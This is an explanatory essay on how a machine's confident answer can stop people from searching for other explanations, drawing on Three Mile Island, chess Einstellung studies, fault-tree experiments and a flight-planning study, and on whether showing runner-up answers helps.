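# How a confident machine answer can stop people looking for other explanations, and whether showing alternatives helps

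## What it means for a machine's answer to end a search

People who run power plants, fly aircraft, read medical scans or keep software running do much of their diagnosis with help from machines. When something looks wrong, an alarm or a program indicates a cause, and a person has to decide whether to act on it or keep looking. Each possible explanation of what people have observed is a *hypothesis*. The machine's first-ranked hypothesis is its *top answer*, and its second is the *runner-up*. Many machines also attach a *confidence* to an answer, which is a probability or a word such as "likely" that stands for one. A confident top answer can stop people from looking for other hypotheses, or lead them to judge the others unfairly when they do look. Designers have tried remedies such as displaying the runner-up, listing more answers, adding a second opinion and showing evidence without a recommendation.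 Experiments on these remedies have produced conflicting results.

### Three Mile Island

One of the most closely investigated cases involved a machine much simpler than any diagnostic program: a light on a control panel.

Just after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The water circulating through the reactor heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam and water out. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's water under enough pressure not to boil. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the pumps stopped. Five seconds later, the pressure had fallen and the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

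The panel light showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that this meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and that the light was not connected to the valve's actual position. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, which is an easy mistake to make. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still writes in its short account of the accident that instruments indicated a closed valve.

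Anyone considering a leak would have seen signs of one in what followed. The pressure kept falling while the temperature of the reactor's water held steady, so cooling could not explain the fall. Two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had learned in training to fear a full pressurizer, because pressure then becomes hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute or so later, the water in the reactor reached its boiling point. Steam bubbles pushed water from the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level gauge climbed while the reactor was losing water. The Commission concluded that keeping the pumps at full flow would have prevented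 the damage to the core even with the valve stuck open.

The temperature of the relief valve's drain pipe was the most direct evidence that the valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required the crew to close the block valve, a backup on the same line, at 130°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, later recalled readings of around 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. He had two explanations. The first was that the pipe always ran hot because one valve or another had been leaking slightly. He remembered earlier readings of about 198°F and sometimes just over 200°F. The second was that the relief valve had just opened, so the pipe would need some time to cool. Neither explanation was foolish. The chronic leak had made the written limits nearly useless, because the crew was used to seeing the pipe above one of them and close to the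 other.

Other signs accumulated. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. At 4:15 a safety disc burst on the tank that collected the relief valve's discharge. At 4:20 instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core because of steam bubbles there. Around the same time Frederick heard by telephone that the sump held more than six feet of water, and the control-room computer gave him the same figure. He did not know where the water was coming from. Since it might be radioactive, he recommended stopping the pumps that were moving it out of the building, and the crew had stopped them by about 4:39. Shortly after 5:00 the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew, worried about damage to the pumps, stopped two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41.

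They received all this through more than 100 alarms, with no way to separate the important from the trivial, and a printer that fell more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

The plant telephoned Brian Mehler, a supervisor, at home at about 5:00, and he arrived at about 5:45. In the NRC's *IE TMI Investigation Interview of Mr. Brian A. Mehler* (1979), recorded seven weeks later, he described a pressurizer full to the top of the gauge and a pressure of roughly 900 pounds per square inch, less than half the normal figure, that would not recover. He could think of two possible reasons, an open valve or a failure of the pressurizer's electric heaters. The heaters' circuit breakers had given trouble before, so a colleague checked them and found them all in order. Mehler called up the temperatures on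 the discharge lines of three valves. Two agreed to within a couple of degrees, but the relief valve's was about 26 degrees higher, although the panel still indicated that this valve was closed. He told Fred Scheimann, the shift foreman, to close the block valve, and the pressure began to rise. The official chronology puts the closing at 6:22.

Mehler had seen less of the evidence than the crew. He had not looked at the sump readings, which were on a panel behind the main console, or looked up earlier temperatures, and he did not learn about the burst disc until later in the day. But he had two candidate causes and a way to test each.

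Mehler's fresh look at the problem probably led the crew to close the valve, but accounts of who closed it do not quite agree. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, recalled asking in a conference call shortly after 6:00 whether anyone had shut the block valve. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, which fits Mehler, but he also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. The remedy came late, as the water had already fallen below the top of the core by 6:15. The Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could refurbish the plant.

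*Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (Ross, 1979), sent to American reactor owners on the NRC's behalf, contains the records of an earlier incident, in which a relief valve stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland on 20 August 1974. There too the pressure fell, steam formed and the pressurizer's level rose off the gauge. The operator closed off the line two to three minutes after the reactor shut down, and the fuel was not damaged. A switch on the valve's stem signalled its position directly to the control room, and the operator could also see the pressure and temperature rising in the tank that received the discharge. An NRC engineer reviewing the incident judged that these indications had given him enough information to work out the problem quickly.

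The other incident happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an American plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reports that operators there closed the block valve about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck. They too had interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because the pressurizer's level was rising. So more than one crew made the mistake about the water level, and the panel light does not fully explain what happened at Three Mile Island. Although the three plants differed in more than their indicators (Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent power) and this was not a controlled experiment, the crew with a direct reading of the valve's position was by far the quickest.

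### Three ways for a wrong answer to survive

People can stick with a wrong answer because they don't look for another one, because they look only for evidence that confirms it, or because they examine the alternatives and wrongly reject them. Something like each of these happened at Three Mile Island. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

The sump is a case where nobody searched for an explanation. Frederick knew there was water where it should not have been and took a sensible precaution, but nobody traced the water back to the relief valve. A prompt from a colleague or a screen to consider an open valve might well have helped.

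The pressurizer's level shows how a search for confirmation works. The level reads high when a system has too much water, but also when the system is boiling and leaking and steam has pushed the remaining water upwards. Someone who believes there is plenty of water will therefore find support for that belief every time they check the gauge. The pressure reading distinguished the two conditions. Eight days after the accident, NRC officials instructed plants to tell their operators not to rely on the pressurizer's level alone, and to examine pressure and other readings as well.

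The drain pipe is a more awkward case of wrongful rejection. After Mehler had asked for the block valve to be closed, the crew told him that they had already called up the same temperatures and seen no difference between the valves. Mehler guessed, and stressed to the NRC interviewers that it was a guess, that the three lines emptied into a common pipe, so heat from the open valve could have warmed all three sensors. If he was right, the crew had run a reasonable test and got a misleading result. Displaying "relief valve open" as a second possibility would have done little for people who had already checked it and thought they had a reason to dismiss it. They needed better evidence, such as Beznau's switch on the valve stem.

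*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Attentional tunnelling* means focusing on one display, task or hypothesis for so long that one neglects others that need attention. The two often occur together, but tunnelling can happen without a machine. Psychologists have produced a similar fixation in chess players who were receiving no advice. At Three Mile Island, the operators' trust in the light looks like automation bias, while their preoccupation with the water level, which their training had encouraged, looks more like tunnelling.

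Stanton (1991), in *Alarm information in fault diagnosis*, used interviews, questionnaires and observation to identify six stages in how operators handle alarms: they observe the alarm, accept it, analyse it, investigate, correct the fault and monitor the result. Each stage needs different information. An alarm that arrives with its cause attached makes it easy to go straight from accepting to correcting, with little of the analysis or investigation in which operators would search for other explanations. Having fewer alarms would not necessarily solve this. Stanton notes that techniques for reducing their number have not always improved operators' performance, perhaps because apparently redundant alarms help people keep up with what the plant is doing.

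### When stopping is the right thing to do

It can be reasonable to accept a machine's answer and move on, since a reliable machine is useful largely because it saves people from searching. A shift supervisor testified that the Three Mile Island control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. An operator who investigated each one would have had no time to run the plant.

People can therefore make two kinds of mistake. *Overreliance* is following the machine when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. A warning that makes people more suspicious of all the machine's answers tends to reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, so a study that measures only one can make a bad interface look good.

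Whether a further check is worthwhile comes down to a simple comparison. Let *p* be the probability that a rival hypothesis is the true one, *L* the loss that people avoid by finding this out in time, and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the machine gives its top answer a confidence of 70%, a check costs 1 unit, and the loss is 10 units. The break-even probability is then 1/10, or 10%. Two different situations can look identical on a screen that shows only the top answer.

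In one case, the runner-up has a 28% chance of being right, and all the answers below it have 2% combined. Checking the runner-up takes 1 unit and saves 0.28 × 10 = 2.8 units on average, so a person who stops at the top answer is making a mistake.

In the other, the remaining 30% consists of thirty rivals at 1% each. Checking any one of them uses 1 unit and prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units. Checking all thirty would use 30 units to prevent an average loss of 3. Stopping is right here, although the machine is just as likely to be wrong as before. Even proof that the top answer was false would not justify going through the list, because finding the correct explanation among thirty equally likely ones takes about fifteen checks on average, and the loss is only 10.

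People need more than the 70% figure to decide whether to keep looking. They also need to know how the other 30% is divided among the rival explanations, which is the best argument for showing the runner-up. The calculation assumes that each check is conclusive and covers only one rival. A single test that could detect any of the thirty rivals would be worth 3 units, three times what it takes to run.

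The size of the loss matters as much as the probabilities. If the loss rises from 10 to 1,000, every one of the thirty rivals is worth checking. At Three Mile Island, the possible loss was also large. The simplest test of the relief valve was to close the block valve and watch the pressure. The Westinghouse engineers whose Beznau report Ross circulated wrote that running that plant with one relief valve closed off was not a safety problem. If the same was roughly true at Three Mile Island, the test cost very little. At an invented price of $10,000, against a loss of $1 billion, it would have been worth running at any probability above one in 100,000. A more exact probability would hardly have helped the crew, because the formula is useful only to someone who already has the hypothesis in mind and has not yet explained it away.

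It also depends on how accurate the machine's percentages are. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. In a well-calibrated machine, answers marked 28% are right about 28% of the time. If they are right only 5% of the time, checking the runner-up saves 0.5 units on average. That is less than the check uses, so the display has prompted people to make a check that doesn't help on average.

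When only two answers are possible and the machine gives a probability for one, showing the other adds emphasis but no information. If a valve must be either open or closed and the machine gives "closed" 70%, anyone can work out that "open" has 30%. The emphasis may still change what people do, for better or worse, but an experiment with only two possible answers cannot show how much people gain from learning how the remaining probability is divided among several alternatives.

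### What showing the runner-up can gain and lose

Even where the runner-up does add information, some people will switch to it when they should not. Consider people who, left to themselves, would always follow the top answer. Their accuracy is then simply the machine's accuracy, *a*. Now show them the runner-up as well. Some of the machine's errors become correctable, namely those in which the runner-up is right. Call the share of errors of this kind *s*, and let *r* be the rate at which people correctly switch in those cases. Against this stands *h*, the rate at which people switch away from a top answer that was right. The change in accuracy is

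(1 − *a*) · *s* · *r* − *a* · *h*.

Switching from one wrong answer to another makes no difference, so it does not appear.

If *s* = 0.6, *r* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.05, the runner-up is right in 60% of the machine's errors, people spot this in 40% of those cases, and they abandon 5% of the machine's right answers. The figures below show the results in 1,000 cases for a fairly good machine and a very good one.

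| Per 1,000 cases | Top answer right 80% of the time | Top answer right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer wrong | 200 | 50 |
| Top answer wrong, runner-up right | 120 | 30 |
| Errors that people correct by switching | 48 | 12 |
| Right answers that people abandon | 40 | 47.5 |
| Net change in right answers | +8 | −35.5 |

With the 80% machine, accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points. With the 95% machine, the same behavior lowers accuracy by about 3.6 points, because people have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones. With these values, the break-even point is a machine accuracy of about 83%, so two experiments on the same display could reach opposite conclusions just because one used a more accurate machine.

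By the same calculation, showing the runner-up with the 95% machine raises accuracy only if people are about 32 times as likely to switch when the runner-up is right as when the top answer is right. With the 80% machine the ratio is just under 7, and in the example it is 8. Making people more willing to switch will not by itself raise that ratio, because *r* and *h* tend to rise together. Both depend on a person's *evidence threshold*, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes, in this case to the runner-up. Someone who lowers the threshold corrects more errors but also spoils more right answers. To correct more errors without spoiling more right answers, people need some way to tell when the runner-up is right, such as knowledge that the machine lacks or an easy test like Mehler's temperature readings.

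A *prediction set* is a list of answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time. Its designers use the machine's past performance to decide how long each list must be. A list of five will contain the right answer more often than a list of two, which raises *s*, but it also gives people more wrong answers to choose from, which may lower *r* and raise *h*.

The formula simplifies real work in two ways. First, it assumes that people would otherwise follow the machine every time, and many do not. Someone who already overrides the top answer now and then may gain more from seeing the runner-up, if it guides their choice when they would have overridden anyway, or less, if they would have thought of the runner-up unaided. Second, the formula treats all errors as equally serious. In a control room, switching away from a right answer can mean closing a block valve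 behind a relief valve that was already shut, while staying with a wrong one can mean losing the reactor. A display that lowers accuracy by three or four points could still be worth having there if the errors it adds do little harm and the ones it prevents are serious.

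## Why a first answer crowds out others: experiments with chess players, fault trees and plant operators

Showing people an alternative answer helps only if they consider it properly, and people who already have a workable idea often don't. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes a 1942 study in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with jugs of known sizes. One simple method solved the first five problems. The next problem looked similar but needed a different method, and many participants called it insoluble, although people who had skipped the first five solved it easily. This is the *Einstellung effect*, named after a German word for a mental set, in which a familiar solution comes to people's minds and keeps them from finding a better one.

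Luchins's participants had picked up their habit minutes earlier. People who diagnose faults for a living know far more, which might keep them from getting stuck or might give them more familiar solutions to get stuck on. Chess is convenient for testing this because ratings measure a player's skill quite precisely.

### A good move that hides a better one

In *Inflexibility of experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a position and asked for White's shortest route to checkmate. The position allowed two routes, both starting with the same queen check. The familiar one is a five-move smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own side's pieces. White gives up the queen to force a black rook to block the king's last escape, then mates with the knight. The shorter route takes three moves. After the first check, White moves the queen to the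 edge of the board and threatens mate on two squares at once, and Black can't cover both.

Every player spotted the smothered mate quickly and then reported looking for something shorter. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) write in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, their own review of the work, that half of the International Masters, 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters found the three-move win. The researchers then moved one black bishop to guard a square the knight needed. With the smothered mate gone, all the players who had missed the shorter win found it.

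To measure how much seeing the smothered mate had hurt the stronger players, the researchers gave the altered position to weaker players who had never seen the original. Among Class A players, who are two standard deviations above the average rating, 63% found the win. Only 13% of Class B players, who are one standard deviation above average, found it, and no average players did. An International Master who could see the smothered mate therefore did about as well as a player three standard deviations weaker who couldn't. In an ordinary game, the weaker player would almost never beat the International Master. Expertise reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, as International Masters still got stuck half as often as Candidate Masters.

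Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters as they searched, one group for each version of the position. Again, nobody in the group with the smothered mate found the shorter win, and everybody in the other group did. The researchers compared how long players looked at three squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and four that mattered only for the shorter win. Players in the first group said they were looking for alternatives, but they kept looking at the smothered-mate squares throughout and spent little time on the others. Players in the second group divided their time evenly at first, then shifted to the squares for the shorter win shortly before they announced it.

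Bilalić and colleagues explain this as a loop. Recognising a familiar pattern activates what a person knows about it, and that knowledge directs attention to the features that fit. The person keeps finding support for the idea, which keeps it active. The rising water level at Three Mile Island may have affected the operators in this way. This can happen even to people who are making an honest effort. The chess players sincerely believed they were already considering other possibilities, which is all that a general on-screen message would have advised. Pointing to a specific alternative, or to the squares where one could be found, seems more likely to help, although the experiment did not test this.

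The familiar idea continued to slow players down after it had stopped being useful. Players who had first struggled with the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while equally skilled players who had not seen the original took 37 seconds. If the same is true of diagnosis, deleting a wrong cause from a display will not fully undo the effect of having shown it.

Sheridan and Reingold repeated the eye-tracking with different positions and partly confirmed the earlier finding. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices, who were active but unrated club players, up to three minutes to choose White's best move. Each of the four positions had a familiar-looking attack in one corner that didn't quite lead to mate, and a better move elsewhere. In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and 8 of the 17 experts chose it, the same number as among the novices. Those players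 kept looking at the corner, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from it. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it and looked away from the corner.

So people can escape a familiar idea when they can see that it fails. This matters for applying the chess results to diagnosis, because the smothered mate in the original experiment was a correct answer that won the game two moves later than necessary. A wrong diagnosis is more like a blunder, but only if something on the screen exposes it. It is more dangerous when it accounts for most of the symptoms, because people then have little reason to abandon it. The evidence that people escape ideas they can see failing is thin, though. It comes from comparing one position of one type with three of another, and players always met the single position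 first, so practice or the particular positions could explain part of the difference.

Sheridan and Reingold also object to using looking time as the only measure. A player may keep looking back at the familiar corner because they are stuck, or because they are working out how a better move elsewhere would affect the pieces there. The experts who found the best move made shorter and more frequent visits to the corner, which suggests they were planning. The objection is weaker for the 2008 experiment, because nobody in the stuck group had found a better move whose effects they could be working out.

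### Causes that are missing from the list

Someone reading a list of possible causes cannot see the causes its designer left out, whereas a chess player can at least see the whole board.

In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this with a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. Their tree for a car that will not start had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. A seventh branch covered all other problems. A group of 93 students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

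People who saw branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief attributed 39 of every 100 failures to them in total. Students who saw the tree without those branches should have moved that share to "all other problems", raising it from 7.8 to 46.8. It rose only to 14.0. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports this result and also describes a version of the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

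Suppose people had no idea that anything was missing and spread the 100 failures over the visible branches in the same proportions as before. "Other" would still rise a little, because fewer branches would share the total. To help judge how bad the actual estimates were, the table compares them with that case and with a full correction.

| Who estimated, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | If nobody noticed the gap | Actual estimate | If people fully allowed for it |
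|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students; battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The students who saw the first pruned tree answered almost exactly as if the missing branches did not exist. They attributed 43.2 failures in 100 to the battery, the same figure that simple rescaling gives. The mechanics did better. Their figure for "other" was more than twice what it would have been had they noticed nothing missing, though still less than half of what it should have been. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems slightly harsh. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

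The same researchers replicated the result in a second study, where they also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. An incomplete list of causes may therefore make the whole problem seem rarer. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A screen that lists valve faults on two lines and pump faults on one may therefore lead people to suspect the valves before they read any percentages.

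People's failure to allow for missing branches is better established than the reason for it. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and causes missing from the tree come to mind less easily. If this is right, naming a specific cause should help far more than adding a line marked "other". The ambiguity explanation is that the borders between categories are unclear, so people may file an unlisted cause under a listed heading. For example, a loose cable could count as a battery problem or as something else. Clearer labels would then fix the problem. The credibility explanation is that people assume whoever drew the tree included the important causes, which would be reasonable for most diagrams. If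 so, an authoritative-looking screen would make the problem worse.

Memory research gives the availability account some support. Bilalić and colleagues mention an experiment in which people had to recall the names of American states. Those given some of the names as examples recalled fewer than those given none. If lists of causes work the same way, a short list could make unlisted causes harder to think of than no list at all.

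The fault-tree task differed from real diagnosis in that the students had no broken car in front of them and didn't have to decide whether to keep looking. A machine that printed "other causes: 30%" would supply the number these students got wrong, but it might not get anyone to investigate, and people would still have to think of the other causes themselves.

### Second faults and early warnings

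In a working plant, the evidence changes while people are still interpreting it. Moray and Rotenberg (1989) recorded the eye movements of people managing a simulated plant in which a second fault followed the first. People tended to stay with the first fault and were slow to deal with the second, which researchers call cognitive lockup. Even a correct first diagnosis can do harm in this situation, because it keeps the person busy. But dealing with faults one at a time is sensible when the first is more urgent, so the delay counts as attentional tunnelling only if the second fault should have been dealt with sooner.

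Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image can miss others, a similar problem known as satisfaction of search. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the chess mechanism may contribute to it, but note that its causes are controversial. Designers should therefore keep new signs of trouble visible while people work on an old one. A ranked list of causes does this badly if its percentages add up to 100, because that implies only one cause can be right. When two faults are present, the top two answers may both be true.

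If people are too busy with one problem to consider another, giving them more time might help. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested this with 61 chemical engineering students in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. The students monitored a simulated depropanizer, a distillation unit that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones, with live readings of 23 variables. When a fault developed, such as a weakening pump, they picked its root cause from a menu of eight causes and "none of the above". The right cause earned 1 point, and a wrong one from the same part of the unit could earn half a point. Each student diagnosed three faults with ordinary alarms and three with a display that also predicted alarms, on average about 28 seconds before they went off. The researchers discarded the first task in each set of three as practice.

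With the predictions, students answered after 124 seconds on average instead of 144, and their average score fell from 0.701 to 0.648. The fall was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the predictions were harmless. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.16 to a rise of about 0.05. Since they answered sooner, the students do not seem to have used any time the predictions saved them to test rival causes.

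The weakest third of the students scored 0.46 without the predictions and 0.29 with them. With the predictions, they also clicked on fewer variables, 3.8 per task instead of 5.75, but a larger share of their clicks went to variables that mattered for the fault, 89% instead of 78%. So the display directed their attention to the right variables, but their diagnoses still got worse. Perhaps they didn't know enough to interpret what they saw, and with the predictions they reached a conclusion before more evidence arrived. Adhitya and colleagues point to the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

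The strongest third scored 0.94 with or without the predictions, but their scores could hardly have fallen, because the researchers grouped people by total score and anyone in the top group had lost at most half a point over all four tasks. Essentially all of the overall drop came from the bottom group, only 20 people whom the researchers picked out afterwards. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on that result. Experienced operators, who supervise far more than one unit, might also behave differently.

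About 77% of the students rated the predictions as helpful. The predictions did make them faster, but their diagnoses were no better. A company that judged the display by asking its users would not have learned that the diagnoses hadn't improved.

### When a machine supplies the first answer

None of these experiments gave people a machine's diagnosis. The chess players were stuck on their own idea, the students with the fault tree had a diagram without a recommendation, and the display in Singapore predicted alarms without naming a cause. Applying the results to a machine that names a cause is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because the loop that Bilalić and colleagues describe needs only an active idea, and an idea from a screen should be enough. But the effect could be stronger or weaker. A player who has worked out a smothered mate knows that it wins, whereas someone reading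 a cause on an alarm panel hasn't verified it. That person might be readier to drop the idea as a result, or might check less because the machine is usually right.

Machines can also cause people to miss things in ways that have no counterpart in the chess experiments. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe several, drawing on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. People may search less, even when they don't trust the software too much, because dealing with many false prompts leaves them less time and concentration for the rest of the image. They may also give the prompts more weight than the designers intended, for instance by dropping a plan to recall a patient because the software marked nothing. Or they may start to require stronger evidence, so that a faint shadow that would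 once have led them to recall a patient no longer does unless the software has marked it.

Alberdi and colleagues present these as plausible conjectures about how the errors arise, but they have evidence against the usual explanation, complacency. In their study, the software increased some readers' errors on some cases, and this could happen even among readers who said they mistrusted it. They also cite an argument that operators with a heavy workload may knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save effort for other tasks, which is sometimes a sensible way to divide their effort.

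Showing the machine's second-choice answer on the screen could help people who search less for other explanations. It may do little for people who have already considered that answer, as with the drain pipe at Three Mile Island. Some airline pilots have also compared several routes and still chosen a poor one.

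## Airline pilots and a flight planner that proposed a poor route

In the early 1990s, thirty airline pilots used an experimental flight planner to route simulated flights around thunderstorms. For ten of them, the computer proposed a route at the start of each problem. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, report how this affected what the pilots looked at, which other routes they considered and their final choice. The computer recommended a plan rather than identifying a cause, and its proposal came with no stated confidence.

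### One planner, three designs

The planner used two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The other listed the altitude, fuel, arrival time and turbulence for each leg of a route. Pilots could compare up to four routes.

The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs. The *sketching* group drew routes by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the time. The *on-request* group could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The *automatic* group had both tools, but when the problem began, the computer had already drawn one detour, the route it found when the limits allowed no turbulence or precipitation. The researchers told these pilots they could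 accept the proposed route, keep the original or develop their own.

All three groups had access to the same weather data. The pilots came from eight airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. They trained for about an hour and a half, then solved the same four problems in the same order while thinking aloud.

### Two problems with a sound proposal

In Case 1, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across a flight from Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area. All thirty pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the on-request and automatic groups chose the computer's route, which turned back towards the destination close to the edge of the storm. Only two of the sketching group chose that route, and six stayed further north.

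The researchers attribute this difference to how the pilots worked. Those who sketched had to choose one leg at a time. When they reached the point where they could turn, they zoomed in and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north than predicted. Nearly all the others looked at a finished route on the national map, where it seemed clear of the weather, and had no particular reason to zoom in on that turn.

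Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake. But the researchers had not expected the difference. They had predicted in general terms that a proposal would make pilots think less about the uncertainty of a forecast, but they did not realise that this applied to Case 1. They admit that they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in their automatic group.

Case 2 shows that a proposal can help people. On a flight from Oakland, California, to Joliet, Illinois, pilots could pass north or south of a line of storms. The distances were nearly equal, but the northern route had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. One pilot in the on-request group and none in the automatic group went south.

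Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind map, so they didn't know about the headwinds. The on-request pilots were even less thorough. Only three of the ten looked at the winds, but nine still went north because the computer's routes made up for what they had missed. This is a benefit, but it depends on the computer being right about whatever the pilot has not checked.

### The route between two storms

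Case 3 was a summer flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. Some storms reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. Pilots could go around them to the east or the west, but both routes had drawbacks.

The computer proposed a route to the east, through a gap between two severe storms. It treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a route that narrowly missed a predicted storm as clear. But summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two might have grown together around the aircraft. The computer offered a western route only if a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, so the limits that sounded most cautious produced the more dangerous route. The researchers had chosen this problem, which used real weather data, because they knew the computer would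 propose a poor route.

Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts are right, but "caused" is too strong for a difference of three pilots. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least as large as four against one would still appear about three times in ten (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* of about 0.3). The true effect of the automatic proposal could plausibly be anything from slightly fewer poor choices to about 60 percentage points more.

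The on-request figure also conflicts with an earlier count. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report, gave the number of poor choices as four of ten in the automatic group, one of seven in the sketching group and none of nine in the on-request group. The final on-request count was three of ten, but one additional pilot could have added only one poor choice, so either the researchers reclassified some routes or one of the counts is wrong. A count of none of nine would suggest to a designer that the danger lies in proposing a route before the pilot has asked for one, whereas three of ten would suggest that routes given on request are about as risky.

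### Looking at other routes and still choosing badly

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route in detail, with flight plans for both on the screen. Only five pilots in the sketching group and three in the on-request group did so. At least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who chose the poor route had therefore looked at a different kind of route first, so the proposal had not stopped them from looking at anything else.

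The table compares Case 3 with Case 2, where the computer's proposal was good.

| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: explored both directions in detail | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 2: chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: explored more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the route between the storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |

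In both cases, the group that explored most also made the most poor choices, so counting the alternatives people looked at is a bad substitute for checking what they chose. The results don't mean that exploring does harm, since the groups differed in other ways and the numbers are small.

The figures also don't establish that a proposal encourages exploration. The difference among the three groups in Case 3 is statistically significant, with a *p* of about 0.02, but in large part because the on-request figure is low. Comparing only the automatic and sketching groups, nine against five, gives a *p* of about 0.14. The automatic group also had a head start because the computer had already drawn one route for them. They needed to add only one of a different kind, while sketching pilots had to draw both.

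The pilots' comments and actions as they worked are more informative. One pilot in the automatic group began by comparing the proposed eastern route with the original, before looking at the weather maps. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence at altitudes up to 29,000 feet in the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and accepted the computer's. But in the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one.

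Several others in his group also saw the proposal, produced a western route themselves, rejected it because of the turbulence and went back to the proposal because they could think of no other route. Their search failed because they compared the two routes unfairly, even though they had found an alternative. Layton and colleagues find two faults in the pilots' reasoning. The pilots dismissed the western route on a single criterion, a strategy that the psychologist Amos Tversky called *elimination by aspects*, instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages together. They then accepted the proposed eastern route by default and showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the forecast for the storms beside it was wrong.

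The computer's route was also almost certain to look best on turbulence, because the computer had chosen it for having none in the forecast. Another route could be better overall and still look worse on that criterion. To find the proposal's weakness, a pilot had to consider something the computer had ignored, such as how far the storms might stray from their predicted positions.

A pilot in the on-request group handled the same difficulty better. He asked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, received the eastern one, and sketched a western alternative. When he found moderate turbulence on it, he raised the altitude of that part of the flight, whereas the pilot in the automatic group had discarded the whole route. He spent a long time comparing routes and weather trends, then chose the western route, knowing he might have to change it later.

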